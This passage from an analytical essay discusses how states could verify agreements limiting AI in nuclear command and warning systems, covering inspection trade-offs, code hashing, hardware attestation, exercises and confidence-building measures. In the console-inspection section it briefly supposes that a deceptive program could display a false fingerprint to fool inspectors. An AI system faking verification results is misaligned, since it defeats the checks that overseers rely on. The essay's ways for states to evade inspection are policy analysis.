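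Coe and Vaynman set out the trade-off in a mathematical model. Suppose state B has promised not to develop a banned capability. Let *m* be the chance that a secret programme would succeed in a given year, and *t* the chance that state A would detect it before it succeeded. *G* is what B would gain from success, *k* is the programme's yearly cost, and *L* is what B would lose if the agreement collapsed. If we ignore the model's discount for future payoffs, B has no reason to cheat as long as

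(*m* + (1 − *m*) × *t*) × *L* ≥ *m* × *G* − *k*

The left side is B's expected loss. B loses the agreement if A detects the programme. B also loses it if the programme succeeds, because the model assumes that B would then reveal its new strength to gain bargaining power. The right side is B's expected gain. If *m* is 10 per cent, *G* is 100, *k* is 1 and *L* is 20, then *t* must be at least 39 per cent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

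They also describe a security requirement, which sets a maximum for *t*. Inspections good enough to reach 39 per cent might show A which of B's command posts to destroy first. If A would be tempted to exploit what it learned whenever *t* was above 25 per cent, B would refuse such inspections. The two states would then fail to agree, even though both would prefer an agreement they could trust.

Negotiators of the INF Treaty found a way to verify a missile ban while limiting inspectors' access. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile facilities at any time and place, but it later concluded that it could not accept such inspections of its own factories. Under the final treaty, a sensor at one production plant showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

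Iraq and the United States never found an equivalent. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. This belief had some basis, since the United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspection body. The 2003 invasion was largely an attempt to end programmes that no longer existed.

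Governments also disagree about how much doubt they can accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, stresses that both numbers were political judgements about acceptable uncertainty and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to distinguish from earthquakes.

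### Distinguishability and integration

Daley also applies to AI two variables from work by Jane Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When it is low, inspectors need to look more closely to detect cheating. Integration is how widely the technology is used in the armed forces and the economy. When it is high, close inspection is more likely to reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement.

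| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Nuclear missiles in silos | Warships |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Uranium enrichment | Satellites and general-purpose AI |

States have limited technologies in three of these four boxes. They accept close inspection of uranium plants, for example, because inspectors learn little there about the country's tanks or aircraft. Technologies in the bottom right box are the hardest to limit. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle, since a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also disable one.

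Most newer decision-support software belongs in that box too. Maven's language model was a version of one that companies and the public also used, and the same platform serves intelligence, targeting and planning. A program written only to process missile warnings has fewer uses, so it belongs further to the left.

That makes the warning program look easier to inspect than it is. Integration measures how many different secrets an inspector might see, but revealing even one can do great harm. An inspector at a nuclear command centre might learn nothing about tanks and still discover how to stop a retaliation order from going out.

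### Four possible limits

Governments have so far pledged human control without specifying what anyone would check. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative agreements must turn this principle into operational safeguards. Such an agreement could limit or require at least four things.

| Agreement | What an inspector would examine | How a state might evade it |
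|---|---|---|
| No automated launch | Connections between warning computers and launch equipment, and who holds the codes | Hide a second connection |
| A required human step | Procedures, logs and the crew's behaviour in drills | Have an officer approve everything with one click |
| No models of certain kinds in NC3 | Lists of equipment and the files on each computer | Run the model in a neighbouring system |
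| Test standards | Test data, results and the version in use | Tune the software to pass the test |

A ban on automated launch is the narrowest of these and the easiest to define. Inspectors could confirm that a command post needs a person to enter a code, but they could never prove that there is no other way to launch. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on both AI and arms control, supports a related ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapon systems for the foreseeable future. A weapon such as Russia's underwater drone might be easier to inspect than a command network because it is a physical object.

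Requiring a human step addresses a more likely danger, that an officer will approve whatever the software recommends. This requirement is also harder to check, because a log can show that someone pressed a button after 40 seconds but not whether that person thought about the decision.

To ban certain models from NC3, the parties would first have to agree on what NC3 is. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in China the term refers mainly to software and applications for command and control. The American definition covers a much larger set of infrastructure. American and Chinese inspectors could therefore have quite different lists of systems to check. The ban could also do harm. McGuire calls the idea of "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to bring large benefits in early warning and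 detection.

Test standards would let states keep those benefits. But a full test report lists the conditions in which the software fails, which an attacker would want to know. As a compromise modeled on the INF sensor, inspectors could learn only whether a system passed.

### One inspection of a warning console

Suppose two states, A and B, agree to run only approved software on their nuclear warning consoles. The software must always show raw sensor readings next to its own assessment, and it must have no way to send a launch order. B has 40 consoles.

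Engineers from both states first read B's program in a guarded room. Once they are satisfied, they compute its cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, a short string that is typically 64 characters long regardless of the program's size. Changing a single letter of the program changes the hash completely, and with a well-designed hash function, nobody has a practical way to write a different program that produces the same hash. A's engineers leave the program behind and take home only the hash.

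Six months later, A's inspectors arrive at a day's notice and choose one console. Technicians switch it off, connect its storage to a separate reading device and compute the fingerprint again, because a deceptive program running on the console could display the expected result. B may fear that the device copies secrets or plants malicious code, while A may fear that B has rigged it. The two states could build several devices together, then choose one at random to use and another to take apart.

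The strings match, so the inspectors know that this console held the approved program when they read it. For that moment, the result is as reliable as a count of re-entry vehicles. The inspection itself reveals very little, but the earlier reading of the code is a larger risk for B because it showed A's engineers how the software separates missiles from noise, which A could use to disguise an attack.

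The next morning, B's contractor issues an update. It may only fix a security flaw, but it changes the program's fingerprint. A's inspectors can tell that the program has changed, but not whether the change is a security fix or a new function that recommends a launch. If A needs 30 days to approve each version and the contractor issues one every month, B will always be running either unapproved software or an outdated version.

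B could also cheat by installing the approved version during the day's notice and removing it after the inspectors leave. Or it could leave the program unchanged and lower the alarm threshold in a separate settings file. The fingerprint would have to cover those settings, along with the internal numbers of any AI model, but operators may have good reasons to adjust the threshold from day to day.

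Suppose B follows every rule. An AI program at its intelligence agency wrongly classifies a routine movement of A's launchers as preparation to attack, and an analyst reports this to the warning centre. The approved software displays the report correctly, and its fingerprint still matches. But B's officers now believe that an attack is a hundred times more likely than usual. In the earlier warning-system example, that belief raised the chance that an alarm meant a real attack from 9 to 91 per cent, even though the sensors and console had not changed.

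A could also ask to inspect B's intelligence agency, but B would almost certainly refuse, because the inspectors would see its sources and the gaps in its knowledge. A more modest rule would require every report that reaches a console to carry a label stating whether AI helped produce it. Inspectors could check for the labels without entering the agency, though they would struggle to tell if an analyst had left one off. The labels would also help B's officers judge the reports they read.

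### Attestation, exercises and outside testers

Continuous monitoring could stop B from swapping programs between inspections. In hardware attestation, a chip records what a computer is running and signs the record with a secret key, so that others can detect tampering. Daley considers this method for the training of advanced AI models. In the main example, the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. Inspectors could start by looking for large data centres, because these need thousands of chips and a great deal of power.

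Such an agreement would miss much of the software in this field. A classifier for missile warning can be small, and a company can openly train a general model for civilian customers before an armed force adopts it. Checking the chips in the consoles themselves would be more relevant, but it would not reveal undeclared consoles.

Attestation can also reveal secrets. An hourly record from each of B's 40 consoles would show A when many of them were switched off, and perhaps when B's warning was weakest. Daley therefore asks for "filterability", which means that the monitoring system separates the answer to the agreed question from everything else and lets the inspected state check what it has disclosed. B's system might report once a month only that all the consoles had passed. Daley says it is conjecture that this would work against a hostile state. The article also describes a vicious circle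 in which a state that fears spying restricts its data, and its rival then becomes more doubtful and demands more access.

Logged exercises can test the crew's behaviour, which no fingerprint covers. B could feed false alarms to its officers while observers from A watched and a recorder stored what appeared on the screens. If the officers rejected all 20 false alarms, that would be encouraging, but a crew that typically accepted 14 per cent of them would still have a 5 per cent chance of rejecting all 20. B could also choose its most sceptical officers for the exercise. The recordings would show A how long the crew took to respond, which B might prefer to hide.

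Outside testers could, in principle, remove the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could receive full access and reveal only whether a state had complied. Both states would have to trust the testers to be impartial. They would also have to trust them to keep out spies, which the experience in Iraq gives them reason to doubt. Few laboratories have both the technical skill and the trust of rival nuclear powers.

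States could begin by testing their own systems. Su and colleagues recommend reliability testing, safety standards and oversight mechanisms. If governments agreed on a test method, each could apply it without sharing the results. This would give engineers on both sides a common idea of what a safe system has to do, though it would not expose cheating. Daley cites as a precedent a group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the nuclear test ban treaty. Software changes too quickly for an effort of that length, so Daley recommends short cycles of testing that experts can revise.

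### Confidence-building measures

Governments can also share information without agreeing to any limits. Fujimoto and Benz explain that such confidence-building measures aim to reduce risk through transparency and cooperation. They think it may be too early for arms control on AI, because countries are still working out how they want to use it, but they consider these measures promising in the meantime.

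Using New START's notifications as a model, a state could give 48 hours' notice before installing major new software in its warning system, so that a rival would be less alarmed if radars or command posts behaved oddly that day. It could also publish a list of steps that always require a person, or invite foreign officers to a demonstration of how its crews handle a false alarm. The demonstration would show how the state avoids mistakes, rather than how well it can fight, as a demonstration meant to deter would.

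ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) reports that non-nuclear states have proposed new confidence-building measures because they find it hard to verify how far nuclear powers have integrated AI. The nuclear powers have promised less. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin pledged dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

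Notifying rivals of software updates can prevent misunderstandings, but it offers little protection against deliberate deception. A government could disclose ten harmless updates and conceal the eleventh. If its rival discovered this during a crisis, the earlier notices might make the omission look more sinister. States should therefore choose kinds of notice they expect to keep giving under pressure.

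### Agreements without inspections

States have sometimes kept agreements that allowed no inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that this happens when a state's own intelligence is good enough relative to its rival's temptation to cheat. The naval treaties between the world wars limited construction of large warships, which spies could monitor, and held down spending on them for more than a decade. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit in this way because they are not large physical objects. Decision-support software is not either, so an agreement to limit it without inspections would have to depend mainly on states having little temptation to cheat.

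Suppose *G*, the gain from cheating, is 30 instead of 100 in the earlier calculation. Both sides of the inequality then equal 2 when *t* is zero, so B has no reason to cheat even though A has no chance of detecting the programme before it succeeds.

A ban on automated launch could be credible even without verification for states with secure missile submarines, which have little to gain from a system that retaliates automatically if their leaders are killed. McGuire argues that removing people from the decision would bring the United States substantial risk for minimal benefit. Rivals can work this out too, so they have some reason to believe an American promise that they cannot check.

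The argument is weaker for a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike, as the Soviet Union did when it built Perimeter in secret. It is even weaker for a ban on AI models in intelligence work. Better intelligence is useful in peace as well as war, so states would always be strongly tempted to cheat.

Software also fits one of the model's assumptions badly. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state that cheats successfully will reveal its new strength, but a state might hide a program that finds missile launchers to keep its rival from learning to defeat it. B would then lose the agreement only if A detected the program. With *G* at 30, the chance of detection would have to be at least 10 per cent, rather than zero, to deter B from cheating. But a hidden program gives B no bargaining power before a war, which lowers *G*.

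Sceptics reply that governments often fail to punish cheating even when they detect it. NIPP (2026), a US think tank critical of arms control, argues that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement, and keeps observing the terms long after its opponents have stopped. The INF Treaty offers some evidence for this, since the United States publicly accused Russia of violating it in 2014 but did not leave until 2019.

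This objection applies to agreements with inspections too. If B expects A to overlook violations, *L* might fall from 20 to 5. With *G* at 30, the chance of detection would have to be 33 per cent to deter B. With *G* at 100, even certain detection would not stop B from cheating, so better inspections could not make up for A's unwillingness to respond.

Another weakness is that a state that keeps an unverified promise may still be suspected of breaking it. Iraq could not convince the United States that its programmes had ended. An unverified promise is least reassuring in a nuclear crisis, when reassurance matters most. A's leaders might suspect that B had secretly automated its missiles, and B would have no quick way to prove them wrong.

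After New START expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described reports of a handshake deal in which the United States and Russia would do nothing drastic for six months. Although the deal was informal, each side could still count the other's silos from space. Satellites could not help verify a handshake deal on software in the same way.

Governments could instead agree on how their forces behave. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* predicts that future agreements will cover behaviour that could escalate a crisis by accident, as well as weapons that states can monitor. For example, two states could promise not to move mobile nuclear launchers out of their bases in response to a computer warning unless a second sensor had confirmed it. Neither could inspect the other's warning software, but each might see by satellite whether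 the other's launchers had moved.
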